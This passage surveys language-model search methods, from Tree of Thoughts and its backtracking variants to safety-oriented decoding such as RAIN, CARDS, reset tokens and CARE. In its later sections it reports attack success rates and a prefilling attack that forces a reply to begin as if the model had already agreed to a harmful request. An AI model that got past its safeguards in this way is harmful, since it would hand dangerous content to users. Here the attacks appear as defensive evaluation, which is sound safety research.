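The fourth row shows what would have happened if the program had always output the best state it visited. It would have solved seven puzzles instead of four, so in three cases the search found the solution but the program output something else.

The evaluator was unreliable too. It sometimes labeled a correct word impossible, probably because these crosswords contain rare and obsolete words that GPT-4 did not recognize. One was "agend", an old form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution of four puzzles but output only one of them. With pruning, it had failed to solve three of those four within 100 steps. Pruning still helped overall, because without it the search used too many of its steps on grids that could not lead to a solution.

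In the last row, the share of words correct falls from 60% to 20% without backtracking, but that version also ran for at most 20 steps and was allowed to overwrite words. Azarmehr and colleagues cite a test in which the normal method, stopped after 20 steps, got 39.5% of words correct. About half of the drop may therefore come from running fewer steps. This is only a rough estimate, because it relies on 20 puzzles and figures from two different papers, but the remaining gap between 39.5% and 20% is still a sizeable benefit from backtracking.

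### Easy questions and mixed models

Yao and colleagues also tried a general-purpose version of Tree of Thoughts on 100 questions from each of two standard benchmarks. The model samples five strategies, votes for one, samples five solutions and votes again. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4 got 86% right with a chain of thought and 90% with Tree of Thoughts. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, it got 82% and 83%. Both differences are within the noise for samples of this size. Yao and colleagues explain that GPT-4 was already good at such questions and that StrategyQA depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. They recommend the method only for tasks on which ordinary prompting fails.

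They then tested how much depends on the model. With GPT-3.5 doing everything, Tree of Thoughts solved 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles. Mixing the two models gave a clear result:

| Model that proposes steps | Model that evaluates them | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Using a weaker evaluator lowered the success rate by ten points, while using a weaker proposer lowered it by 43. Yao and colleagues conclude that generating good steps is the bottleneck in this puzzle. This makes sense, because the evaluator can only choose among the steps the proposer generates.

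### Where it looks ahead and where it goes back

Yao and colleagues describe the method as looking ahead and backtracking where necessary. Both descriptions need qualifying.

Lookahead takes place inside the evaluation prompt, which instructs the model to try a few combinations as part of judging a state. The search program itself never simulates a continuation, unlike in NeuroLogic A*esque. For the numbers 5, 5 and 14, the model can write that 5 + 5 + 14 = 24 and answer "sure". For a crossword, it can reject a state because no English word starts with "tzxc". The model writes these short trials to justify a rating, and the program uses only the rating. How far ahead the evaluation looks depends on what the model tries.

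The breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts does not backtrack. Step 4 of the algorithm keeps the best b of the states just created, and the next round generates thoughts only from those. With b = 5, a state ranked sixth in the first round is never revisited, even if all five states that were kept turn out to be dead ends. Sharon classifies this as beam pruning "without backtracking". The best-known result, 74% on the Game of 24, therefore comes from a search that only moves forward, as do the creative writing results. Only the crossword search returns to earlier states. The released code has a breadth-first program for the Game of 24 and the writing task, and a separate depth-first notebook for crosswords.

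The crossword search discards text that the model actually wrote, unlike the simulated words that NeuroLogic A*esque discards. This text is intermediate work, and the program returns a single grid at the end, so a user would never see a word disappear.

In the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts searches much as NeuroLogic A*esque does, although Yao and colleagues distinguish their method by its purpose, which is solving problems instead of writing sentences. Both methods repeatedly extend a set of prefixes, score the results with some form of lookahead, keep a fixed number and permanently discard the rest.

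The two methods score candidates differently. NeuroLogic A*esque adds the probability of the text so far to its estimate for the rest of the text, so an improbable prefix lowers the score. Tree of Thoughts ignores a step's probability once the model has proposed it. An equation that the model would rarely have written first can win if the evaluator rates it as likely to lead to 24. Most chains already fail at the first step, so a large part of the method's task is to avoid relying on the model's first preference.

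### What comes from classical search

Sharon sets out Tree of Thoughts in the vocabulary of heuristic search, the branch of AI that produced A*. A search problem has states, a function that generates successors, a test for whether a state is a goal, and the two numbers that A* adds up, here called g and h. Each part has a counterpart:

| Classical search | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|
| State | the problem and the thoughts so far |
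| Successor function | the prompt that samples or proposes thoughts |
| Path cost, g | none; every step costs zero |
| Estimate of what remains, h | the model's rating or vote |
| Goal test | a program check (puzzles) or the model's own judgement (writing) |

Tree of Thoughts takes its search methods entirely from earlier work. The breadth-first version is a beam search, and the depth-first version with a threshold is a standard textbook algorithm. Breaking a problem into partial solutions goes back to Newell and Simon, as Yao and colleagues note.

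Tree of Thoughts claims one novelty, the source of its heuristic. Earlier search programs used heuristics that a programmer wrote, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or that the program learned in training, as in the Go program AlphaGo. In Tree of Thoughts, a general language model reasons about the state in words and estimates how promising it is when prompted. This is more convenient, because the same model can judge a set of numbers, a half-filled crossword and a plan for a story without anyone writing a new evaluation function.

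Using a language model's rating as h loses A*'s guarantee of finding the lowest-cost solution. That guarantee holds if h never overestimates the remaining cost, a property called admissibility. The model's rating estimates the chance of success on a scale that has no fixed relation to the number of steps left, so it must be converted, for example by h = −log(chance of success), before it can be added to a path cost. Sharon examined a dozen implementations of tree search with language models and found none that calculates h from an explicit model of the problem. Where a program check exists, it tests only finished answers. Open-ended writing has no such check, so the search may drop a branch because it ranked lower, even if nothing was wrong with it.

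A classical successor function returns the same successors every time, and most proofs about search rely on this, but a language model can return different thoughts for the same prompt. There are also far too many possible thoughts to list, so the search covers only a sample of each node's branches. Sharon's survey includes, as a boundary case, a tool that restricts the choice of each token while a model writes a database query. The tool's unit of search is too small to be called a thought, but the tool still fits the same table, which suggests that the classical vocabulary is broad.

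### How much going back is needed

Azarmehr and colleagues asked what the best possible search would look like if the program could return to any earlier state at any time. They count each generated state as one step and define OPT(x) as the expected number of steps needed to reach a solution from state x under the best strategy. Their answer is surprisingly simple:

1. Hold on to one state, at first the problem itself.
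2. Generate a next state from it.
3. If the new state has a lower OPT, move to it. Otherwise discard it and try again from the state already held.
4. Stop when a solution appears.

The resulting tree is one central path with single discarded states branching off it. The program never needs to go back more than one step, because a state that was worse than the current one stays worse.

Retrying individual steps can greatly reduce the work needed to solve a problem. Suppose a problem has ten sequential steps, each attempt at a step has an even chance of being right, and a wrong step can never be repaired. A search that retries each step until it succeeds needs 20 attempts at steps on average. A single chain succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so it takes about 710 independent chains to have an even chance that at least one succeeds.

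The proof assumes that the program knows OPT exactly, but a program that uses a language model as evaluator does not. Azarmehr and colleagues also prove that if errors fall in the worst places, any search can take exponentially many steps, even when every estimate is within a few percent of the truth. Random, independent errors do much less harm, since the program can ask several times and combine the answers. A language model's errors are probably somewhere in between, because it will make some of the same mistakes every time, like rejecting "agend".

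For their experiments, they therefore gave up the strict caterpillar. Their program picks the next state to extend at random from all the states seen so far, strongly favoring those with good ratings. With GPT-4, it solved 81% of the Game of 24 puzzles using 15,300 tokens, compared with 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts. They counted a success if either of two runs found a solution. Part of the saving comes from stopping as soon as the program finds a solution, while the breadth-first search has to finish each layer before it starts the next. On 100 puzzles, a lead of seven points is suggestive but not conclusive. On the crosswords, their method got 50.0% of words right, compared with 39.5% for the version of Tree of Thoughts limited to 20 steps, and it solved three of the 20 puzzles instead of one.

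Liu (2024), in *Plan of Thoughts*, had already added backtracking to the Game of 24. At each point, a Monte Carlo planner chooses whether to continue from the current thought, return to the previous one, or request a different thought. The method solved 89.4% of the puzzles with GPT-3.5 proposing the steps and GPT-4 Turbo evaluating them, whereas Yao and colleagues' mixture of a weak proposer and a strong evaluator had reached 31%. A weak proposer is therefore less of a bottleneck if the search can keep requesting alternatives. The program had up to an hour per puzzle, though it solved 83.7% of them within ten minutes, and Liu does not report how many tokens the method used.

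### Branching by choice of action

These variants change the order in which the search visits states. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) instead change how the search generates branches. They argue that thoughts sampled from the same prompt are much the same. Raising the randomness makes the samples more varied but tends to make the text worse.

Their method has three parts. A controller, which is itself a language model, chooses the next step's action from a written list. A generator then writes the step. The program supplies the opening words, which forces the generator to follow the action. An evaluator scores the results, and beam search keeps the best. If the task is to argue for a ban on single-use plastics, the controller might pick the action "give an example" and the subtopic "success of existing bans". The generator's step then has to start with "For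 example" and might go on to discuss California's ban. The controller can also judge the reasoning sufficient and trigger the final answer, whereas Tree of Thoughts usually runs for a fixed number of steps.

Bamberger and colleagues measured the effect on creative prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many of a model's responses are meaningfully different. Each method wrote eight responses per prompt with the model Qwen3-30B. At medium randomness, the results were:

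| Method | Distinct responses out of 8 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2.59 | 2.31 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 2.27 | 1.99 |
| Tree of Thoughts, actions listed in the prompt | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| STATe-of-Thoughts | 4.57 | 3.52 |

Listing the actions in the prompt helped only a little, so most of the gain must come from forcing the opening words. With Tree of Thoughts, eight samples gave little more than two distinct responses. This casts doubt on Yao and colleagues' advice to sample when thoughts are long, which assumes that independent samples will be diverse. The test used trees only one step deep to isolate the branching, so it does not show how either method performs when searching over several steps.

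Because every branch carries a record of its actions, the method can also help explain why one text beats another. Bamberger and colleagues generated 5,000 arguments and fitted a statistical model that predicts an argument's rating from the actions behind it. The order and combination of actions predicted the ratings better than the presence of individual actions did. They then had the program write arguments from promising sequences it had not tried, and these beat randomly chosen ones in 78.7% of comparisons. Language models judged the comparisons, and in a check with 288 people, one of these models agreed with the human majority on 72% of pairs.

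The method only works with models that let a program write the beginning of their reply, which the interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini do not allow. It also needs someone to write a useful list of actions for each task, and it can add new steps but not revise old ones. It still uses the beam search of 2023, so a line of argument dropped in one round never returns. Bamberger and colleagues name Monte Carlo tree search as a possible replacement.

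## Rewinding draft text to keep answers harmless (RAIN)

RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive INference) is a search method for making a model's answers harmless without training the model. Li and colleagues released it in 2023 and presented it at ICLR in 2024. In one of their examples, the prompt is a request for a music producer's home address. The model replies with a full street address under ordinary decoding, but with RAIN it replies that it does not have the address and suggests the producer's official website.

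Developers usually make models harmless through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Li and colleagues point out that RLHF requires a lot of labeled data and four models or model parts in memory, each with billions of parameters. A variant called RLAIF replaces the human ratings with an AI model's, but still requires prompts and training.

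RAIN rests on two ideas from earlier work. The first is the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost everything it knows in its first training on large amounts of text, and later training mostly teaches it which kind of text to produce. If that is right, a program could get good answers by choosing among texts that the model can already write. The second idea, which RLAIF also uses, is that a model that writes harmful text can often label that text as harmful. RAIN therefore uses the same model to write the text and judge it.

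Li and colleagues distinguish RAIN from Tree of Thoughts by its aim, "safety alignment", and by its mechanism, which they call "dissimilar" without explaining how. The mechanisms differ in at least two ways. Tree of Thoughts searches over reasoning steps, which a user need not see, while RAIN searches over short pieces of the answer itself. The breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts rates each set of candidates once and moves on, while RAIN returns to the same starting point many times before it commits to any text.

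### The inner loop

RAIN builds an answer from blocks of a few tokens each. Before committing a block, the program grows a small tree of simulated text. The root is the question plus the answer so far, and every other node is a block that could follow the text above it. For each block, the program records its probability p according to the language model, its value v, and the number of visits n. It then repeats five steps:

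1. Select. Starting at the root, move to the child block with the highest selection score, then to that block's best child, and so on until reaching a block with no children.
2. Self-evaluate. Prompt the language model to judge whether the text up to this point is harmful.
3. Update. Include the result in the value of every block on the path, and raise their visit counts.
4. Extend. Sample several possible next blocks from the language model and attach them to the tree.
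5. Rewind. Return to the root, keeping the tree and all its numbers.

The loop stops after a maximum number of rounds. It can stop earlier, after a minimum number of rounds, if the most visited block directly below the root has a high enough value.

RAIN's search is a form of MCTS in which the model evaluates the unfinished text directly, without a separate rollout to the end.

The evaluation prompt offers two options, A for "harmless", which scores +1, and B for "harmful", which scores −1. Because a model may prefer the letter A whatever it stands for, the program runs the prompt again with the labels swapped and averages the two scores, so a model that always picks A gets 0. Human preferences enter the method only through this prompt, so a developer who wants answers with some other quality only has to rewrite it.

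A block's value is the average score of all the simulated texts that begin with it. If the tree contains "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense", the value of "Robbing is" is the average of their scores.

### The selection rule

The selection score of a block is

v + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to the block and its siblings, and c is a constant, which Li and colleagues set to 2. The first term favors blocks that have led to harmless text. The second favors blocks that the model finds probable and the search has seldom tried. The rule comes from a 2011 algorithm called PUCT and differs from the MCTS rule in the first section mainly by including the probability p.

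Suppose that the question is about robbing a bank and the model has proposed two opening blocks, "To rob" with probability 0.6 and "Robbing is" with probability 0.3. Before the first visit, the second term is zero for both, so the program takes the more probable one. The model labels "To rob" harmful, so its value becomes −1. The search then goes as follows:

| Visits so far (N) | Score of "To rob" | Score of "Robbing is" | Next choice |
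|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 2 = −0.4 | 0 + 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1 = 0.6 | "Robbing is" |
| 2 | −1 + 2 × 0.6 × 1.41 / 2 = −0.15 | 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 1.41 / 2 = 1.42 | "Robbing is" |

The second row covers the case where the model labeled "Robbing is" as harmless. On this visit, the search continues to one of the blocks that follow "Robbing is".

If every text that begins with "Robbing is" scores +1, the search still tries "To rob" again after 14 visits, because by then the second term for "To rob" has grown large enough. This makes sense because the sentence could still turn out harmless, as in "To rob a bank is a crime".

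RAIN also has two shortcuts. The first spreads a score to similar blocks that the search did not visit. A separate pre-trained model, Sentence-BERT, turns each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a block is similar enough to a sibling that has just received a score s, the program updates its value to

(v × n + w × s) / (n + w)

where w is 0.2 times the similarity, and it also adds w to the visit count. Take a block with one visit and a value of 1, whose sibling has just scored −1. If the similarity is 0.5, w is 0.1 and the block's value falls to 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. (The example with "To rob" assumes that the two blocks are too different for this.) RAIN therefore does need one additional model, though a far smaller one than the reward model in RLHF.

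The second shortcut adds a new candidate when all the children of a node have low values and similar meanings. Without this shortcut, the search would keep choosing among a few equally bad options.

### The outer loop

When the inner loop stops, the program adds the most visited block below the root to the answer and starts a new search from the longer text. Li and colleagues say that the visit counts serve as probabilities for the next block, but their pseudocode takes the most visited one. In the example, "Robbing is" has 13 of the first 14 visits, so the program would choose it.

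When RAIN rewinds, it drops only simulated text. A block stays once the program has committed it, even if the model later labels every possible continuation harmful. A user watching the reply appear would see pauses but no disappearing words, whereas some methods delete text the model has already written.

The model's own probabilities matter less in RAIN than in NeuroLogic A*esque, which adds them to every candidate's score. In RAIN they mostly determine which blocks the search tries first, and the values matter more as visits accumulate. An improbable block can be chosen if the model proposed it and it keeps leading to harmless text.

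### Harmless answers and the judge behind them

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful. Most of the models were versions of Meta's LLaMA without safety training. The main baseline was best-of-500, in which the model scored its own answers.

The table also lists the accuracy of each model's self-evaluation on this dataset, again according to GPT-4.

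| Model | Self-evaluation accuracy | Harmless, ordinary decoding | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 91.1% | not reported | 98.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

With LLaMA 30B, RAIN cut the share of harmful answers from 17.8% to 3.0%, and Li and colleagues report that the answers were no less helpful. On this model, RAIN did about as well as RLHF and RLAIF, or better. With smaller models, helpfulness fell slightly, and with the very small GPT-neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters), RAIN did no better than ordinary decoding.

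RAIN's gains are much less certain at 7B than at 30B. The percentages for both models match whole numbers of answers out of 202, so the test set probably had about that many questions. If so, RAIN's lead over ordinary decoding is 10 or 11 answers at 7B, or between one and one and a half standard errors. At 30B it is 30 answers, or about five standard errors.

The 7B models were also barely better than a coin toss at judging their own text. Averaging over many judgements can compensate for a poor judge, but only up to a point. Suppose that a judge is right with probability a, whether a text is harmful or harmless, and that its errors are independent. A harmless text then scores m = 2a − 1 on average and a harmful one scores −m. To separate them by two standard errors, the search needs about

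2 × (1 − m²) / m²

judgements of each. That is about 3 at an accuracy of 81%, about 40 at 61%, and about 1,250 at 52%. No search of practical length could make 1,250 judgements per candidate. If the 7B gains are real, some of them may come from something other than self-evaluation, such as the search's preference for probable blocks.

LLaMA 30B's answers were harmless 82% of the time, so a judge that labeled them all harmless would be right 82% of the time, slightly above the 30B model's own accuracy as a judge. Li and colleagues do not report how many harmful texts each model caught or how many harmless ones it rejected. The 30B model must have distinguished harmful from harmless texts to some extent, since using it to pick the best of 500 answers did better than taking a single answer.

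Best-of-500 probably did poorly because an unreliable judge had to pick out a harmless answer. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the space of possible texts is too large for random sampling. Their own results seem to conflict with this, since a model that gives a harmless answer 82% of the time will usually produce plenty of them in 500 attempts. Best-of-500 judges each complete answer, whereas RAIN averages many judgements of texts that share a beginning, which would explain how RAIN could do better with the same judge.

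In RAIN, the evaluator's quality probably matters more than the proposer's, because harmless answers are common. In the Game of 24, good first steps were rare, so a weaker proposer hurt Tree of Thoughts far more than a weaker evaluator did.

Ten people who were not authors of the paper also rated answers from LLaMA-2 13B without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 89.5% of the ordinary answers and 96.6% of RAIN's answers as harmless. Both figures are slightly lower than those from GPT-4's ratings, but the gain of about seven points is the same.

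### Truthfulness, sentiment and ablations

Li and colleagues then changed the evaluation prompt to look for other qualities. They tested LLaMA-2-chat 13B, which Meta had already trained to be safe and helpful, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The share of answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged truthful rose from 69.2% to 74.1%, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 68.5% to 72.8%.

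Ordinary decoding produced the claim that the platypus has no backbone, while RAIN produced the correct answer that all mammals are vertebrates. For a question about the effects of a circle of salt, the ordinary answer described protection against negative energies. RAIN's answer left out the magical claim but included the false claims that there is no such thing as a circle of salt and that salt cannot form circles. The self-evaluation prompt for this task has the model judge whether the answer agrees with objective facts, so RAIN can only correct mistakes that the model detects during self-evaluation.

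The largest gains came from a task in which the model had to continue the beginning of a film review with a positive opinion:

| Model | Positive reviews, ordinary decoding | Positive reviews, RAIN |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| Alpaca 7B | 72.5% | 94.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.4% | 89.1% |

These models are the same size as those that gained only about five points on harmlessness. A likely explanation is that a 7B model is much better at judging whether a reviewer likes a film than whether an answer is harmful. Li and colleagues do not report how accurately the models judged sentiment, which would show whether this is right.

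The RAIN paper tests what each part of the method contributes by removing the parts one after another and measuring how often LLaMA-2-chat 13B gives harmful answers to attack prompts. The rate was 19% with the full method, 22% without the similarity shortcut, 25% when the shortcut for adding candidates was also removed, and 27% when c was also set to zero, so that the search no longer favored seldom-tried blocks. Each part helps a little, but the basic loop still works without them.

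RAIN also made automatically generated attack prompts less effective against Vicuna models of three sizes. Li and colleagues caution that they did not test adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defense in mind.

### Time

RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary decoding with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. Best-of-500 takes about 500 times as long. On the page for the released code, Li and colleagues attribute the lower overhead with larger models to those models being safer. This fits the stopping rule, because the inner loop ends early when the model labels most of the simulated text harmless.

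RAIN makes users wait four times as long, which is a lot for a chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest using it to generate training data and then fine-tuning the model on that data, instead of running RAIN for each answer. This would give up the aim of avoiding training, but the developer would still not need people to label data.

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 papers and tested a selection of the methods on four models. It left out the class that contains RAIN because of its "significantly higher inference time" on the researchers' hardware. The paper does not report the measured time, so it cannot be compared with the fourfold figure.

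### Self-evaluation without a tree

A developer can use self-evaluation without RAIN's search. Si and colleagues describe a defense in which the model writes a complete reply, a second prompt checks it for harmful content, and the program refuses to answer if the check fails. This needs only one draft and one check. RAIN can instead find a different answer. When someone asked how to hack a computer, it advised against hacking and suggested helping the owner improve their security. But many of its other published examples are plain refusals, which the simpler method could also produce.

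SAGE, another method in the same survey, is based on the observation that a model can recognize an unsafe request and still give an unsafe answer. Its prompt makes the model state a safety judgement before answering, in a single pass. RAIN also relies on a model's ability to recognize unsafe content that it might still write, but it has the model judge the answer instead of the request.

Judging an incomplete answer is harder than judging a finished one. *Root Defence Strategies* (2024), a paper on safe decoding, found that models can consistently tell harmful output from harmless output at several points during generation. But it also includes a reply that begins "The best way of stealing a car is" and continues with "not advisable". A judge that reads only the first half would have good reason to reject it. RAIN handles such cases by averaging scores over continuations, but only if the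 search returns to a block after a bad first score.

### A rerun with two 7B models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, ran RAIN on two 7B models alongside their own method, CARDS. They used two sets of harmful requests, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer, so lower is better:

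| Method | LLaMA 7B, AdvBench | LLaMA 7B, SafeRLHF | Mistral 7B, AdvBench | Mistral 7B, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 100% | 96% | 71% | 85% |
| Best-of-N | 95% | 93% | 67% | 88% |
| RAIN | 95% | 95% | 68% | 89% |
| CARDS | 93% | 91% | 63% | 82% |

RAIN hardly changed the results, and on one of the four tests it did worse than ordinary decoding. This agrees with the original paper's finding that 7B models judge their own text poorly. It does not contradict the result for LLaMA 30B, because both models in the rerun were much smaller. None of the methods made the 7B models safe. Even with CARDS, LLaMA 7B answered more than nine in ten requests harmfully.

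RAIN did better on ordinary HH questions, where the judges rated helpfulness and harmlessness together on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised GPT-4's average rating of LLaMA 7B from 5.26 to 5.84, compared with 5.80 for best-of-N and 6.28 for CARDS.

CARDS replaces self-evaluation with a trained reward model and scores larger units. The language model writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new unit of meaning begins. The program treats the text up to that point as a segment, and the reward model scores the answer including the segment. If the score r reaches a threshold τ, the program keeps the segment. Otherwise, it keeps it with probability

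exp((r − τ) / β)

and samples a new one if it does not. With β = 0.7, the value used in the main tests, a segment that scores half a point below the threshold has a 49% chance of staying, and one that scores a full point below has a 24% chance. The threshold rises as the answer grows, because longer texts tend to get higher rewards.

In a test on HH data, the reward model scored these segments almost as accurately as it scored complete answers, and more accurately than the model's self-evaluation scored partial text. LLaMA 7B took 76 minutes to generate 100 answers with CARDS and 235 minutes with best-of-N. Like RAIN, CARDS never removes a segment it has kept.

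### Trained scorers in place of self-evaluation

Most later work has also used separate scorers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 paper on combining safety with helpfulness, gives an overview of the field, and the methods it lists for steering text during generation rely on reward models or on scorers trained to rate prefixes.

One early example is *DeAL* (2024), which scores candidate tokens with nearly the same formula as NeuroLogic A*esque, except that the estimate of the future can come from a reward model trained to detect harm instead of the probability of a missing word. When instructed to be safe, MPT-7B-instruct still produced harmful text 37% of the time on one set of questions and 57% on another. Human raters judged DeAL's answers better overall than those produced with the safety instruction. Since this was also a 7B model, the result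 supports the view that RAIN's weakness at this size comes from its judge and not from the search.

### Search against best-of-N at equal cost

RAIN beat best-of-500 in far less time, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with a best-of-N that takes the same time as RAIN. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saffron-1*, made an equal-time comparison for other search methods and found that best-of-N did better. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to detect unsafe text, scored them. To make the test difficult, they forced each answer to begin as if the model had already agreed to a harmful request.

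At about 90 trillion operations per answer, roughly 50% of answers were harmful with best-of-N, compared with 70% with beam search and 80% with DeAL, classified as MCTS. More search reduced the share of harmful answers but required too much computation. When beam search considered four continuations per prefix instead of two, the harmful share fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Two steps of lookahead in the MCTS method lowered the share only from 90.6% to 87.5%.

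The reason is that best-of-N scores each answer once, while a tree search scores many candidates at every step. Qiu and colleagues add that methods for reasoning can often compare final answers and take a majority vote, which is impossible when a question has no fixed answer. The sample was small, however. All four percentages match whole numbers of prompts out of 32, which would make the improvement from lookahead a single prompt.

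The solution is a scorer that rates all possible next tokens in one call, while an ordinary scorer needs one call per token. It was trained on four million scores for individual tokens, and search using it beat best-of-N by a wide margin.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) reports evidence for checking during generation even without such a scorer. Best-of-N took more than 40 seconds per answer and had the highest average safety risk. The paper's own method had a lower risk and took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when it stored and reused earlier computations.

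Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. In the *Saffron-1* test, the model wrote at most 32 tokens, so best-of-N wasted little computation on answers it later discarded. Rejecting a bad beginning early saves more computation when answers are longer. Neither study included RAIN, which scores blocks instead of single tokens but uses the full language model as its judge. It is therefore still unknown how RAIN would compare with best-of-N on a large model given equal computation.

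## Deleting unsafe text during generation (reset tokens and CARE)

RAIN simulates text before committing any of it, even for the many answers that would have been harmless anyway. Other methods let the model write normally and delete text only after something has gone wrong, so harmless answers need little extra computation. The drawback is that a user watching the reply appear may read harmful text before it is deleted.

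### A token that discards the draft

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to discard their own text using a reset token added to the vocabulary. When the model generates this token, the program deletes everything before it and returns only what follows. In one example, a user requests a manifesto that calls for violence. The model writes "Sure,", then the reset token, and then asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

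The discarded draft stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer second answer. The method assumes one reset per answer, because the text after a reset is almost always safe.

Training starts from a prompt x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, reads randomly chosen beginnings of the unsafe answer until it finds one that it labels unsafe. The first stage of training then maximizes

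log p(reset, y⁺ | x, beginning of y⁻) + log p(y⁺ | x)

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe beginning, and the second trains it to answer well from the start. The unsafe beginning appears only as context, to the right of the bar, so the training does not make the model more likely to write it.

The second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better answer begins unsafely, resets, and then answers safely, while the worse one is the complete unsafe answer. In others, the better answer is safe throughout, while the worse one begins safely, resets, and then turns unsafe. On harmful test prompts, Llama 3 8B reset 0.2% of the time after the first stage and 49.9% of the time after the second.

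The comparison models had the same training data without resets. The test set contained 1,033 harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers:

| | Gemma 2 2B, no resets | Gemma 2 2B, resets | Llama 3 8B, no resets | Llama 3 8B, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, greedy decoding | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe answers, sampling | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| At least one unsafe answer in ten samples | over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |
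| Helpfulness (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 5.20 | 4.96 | 6.68 | 7.12 |

The gains are largest under sampling, which is how most chatbots run. A single sample from a model with resets was safer than the ordinary models' answers, even when a classifier picked the safer of two. Helpfulness fell slightly for one model and rose for the other. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training data and scored the results, so harmful text that it misses would be missing from both.

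Resets also helped against deliberate attacks. They cut the success rate on Llama from 85.0% to 2.6% for attacks that forced the answer to begin as if the model had already agreed. Other attacks still succeeded up to 37% of the time on Llama and 60% on Gemma, and Zhang and colleagues consider none of the models adequately protected.

On the harmful prompts, users waited an average of one second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. A developer can make resets less likely by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level, while subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

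### A hidden buffer and a guard model

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, left the language model untrained and relied on a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the question and the answer so far and labels the answer safe or unsafe. Hu and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS 2025. It works as follows:

1. The model writes as usual, but the program holds the newest b tokens in a hidden buffer and shows the user only the text before them.
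2. After every b/2 new tokens, the guard checks the whole answer, including the buffer.
3. If the guard labels the answer unsafe, the program deletes the buffer and restores the model's internal state from b tokens earlier.
4. In a separate request, the program gives the model the question and its draft and prompts it for a brief self-criticism that starts with an apology.
5. The program puts this self-criticism into the empty buffer, and the model continues from there.
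6. The guard checks the new text, and the program repeats steps 3 to 5 up to N times.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from the BeaverTails safety dataset, with b = 40 and N = 5. Quality is the model's win rate against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. The wait is the number of tokens the model writes out of the user's sight, which is b for the first buffer plus b for each retry.

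Hu and colleagues also tried other ways of changing the second attempt. Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores that an uncensored version of the model gives each token, which pushes the text away from what that version would write. Reward-guided decoding adds a safety score from the guard to each candidate token's score.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
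| No intervention | 12.28% | not reported | none |
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | near 0 | none |
| Rollback, then sample again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback, then reward-guided decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, then self-criticism (CARE) | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Contrastive decoding on every token ruins the answers, but it does much less damage when the program uses it only after an alarm.

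The third row shows that retrying alone helped little. After up to five new attempts, the model still gave about 82% as many harmful answers as before. If every harmful answer had used five independent attempts, each attempt would have had only about a 4% chance of succeeding. The question and the beginning of the answer had not changed, so the model mostly wrote the same kind of text again. The harmful share was 6.09% with the opening apology alone, 5.79% with the instruction to reflect alone, and 4.53% with both.

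A larger buffer helped more than extra retries. With a 20-token buffer, the share of harmful responses levelled off at around 4.5% regardless of the number of retries. With one retry and longer buffers, it fell to about 1% at a wait of 120 tokens, the longest that a 60-token buffer with one retry can cause. Deleting more text probably removes more of what led to the harmful output, and it leaves room for a complete self-criticism. Quality declined gradually with both more retries and longer buffers.

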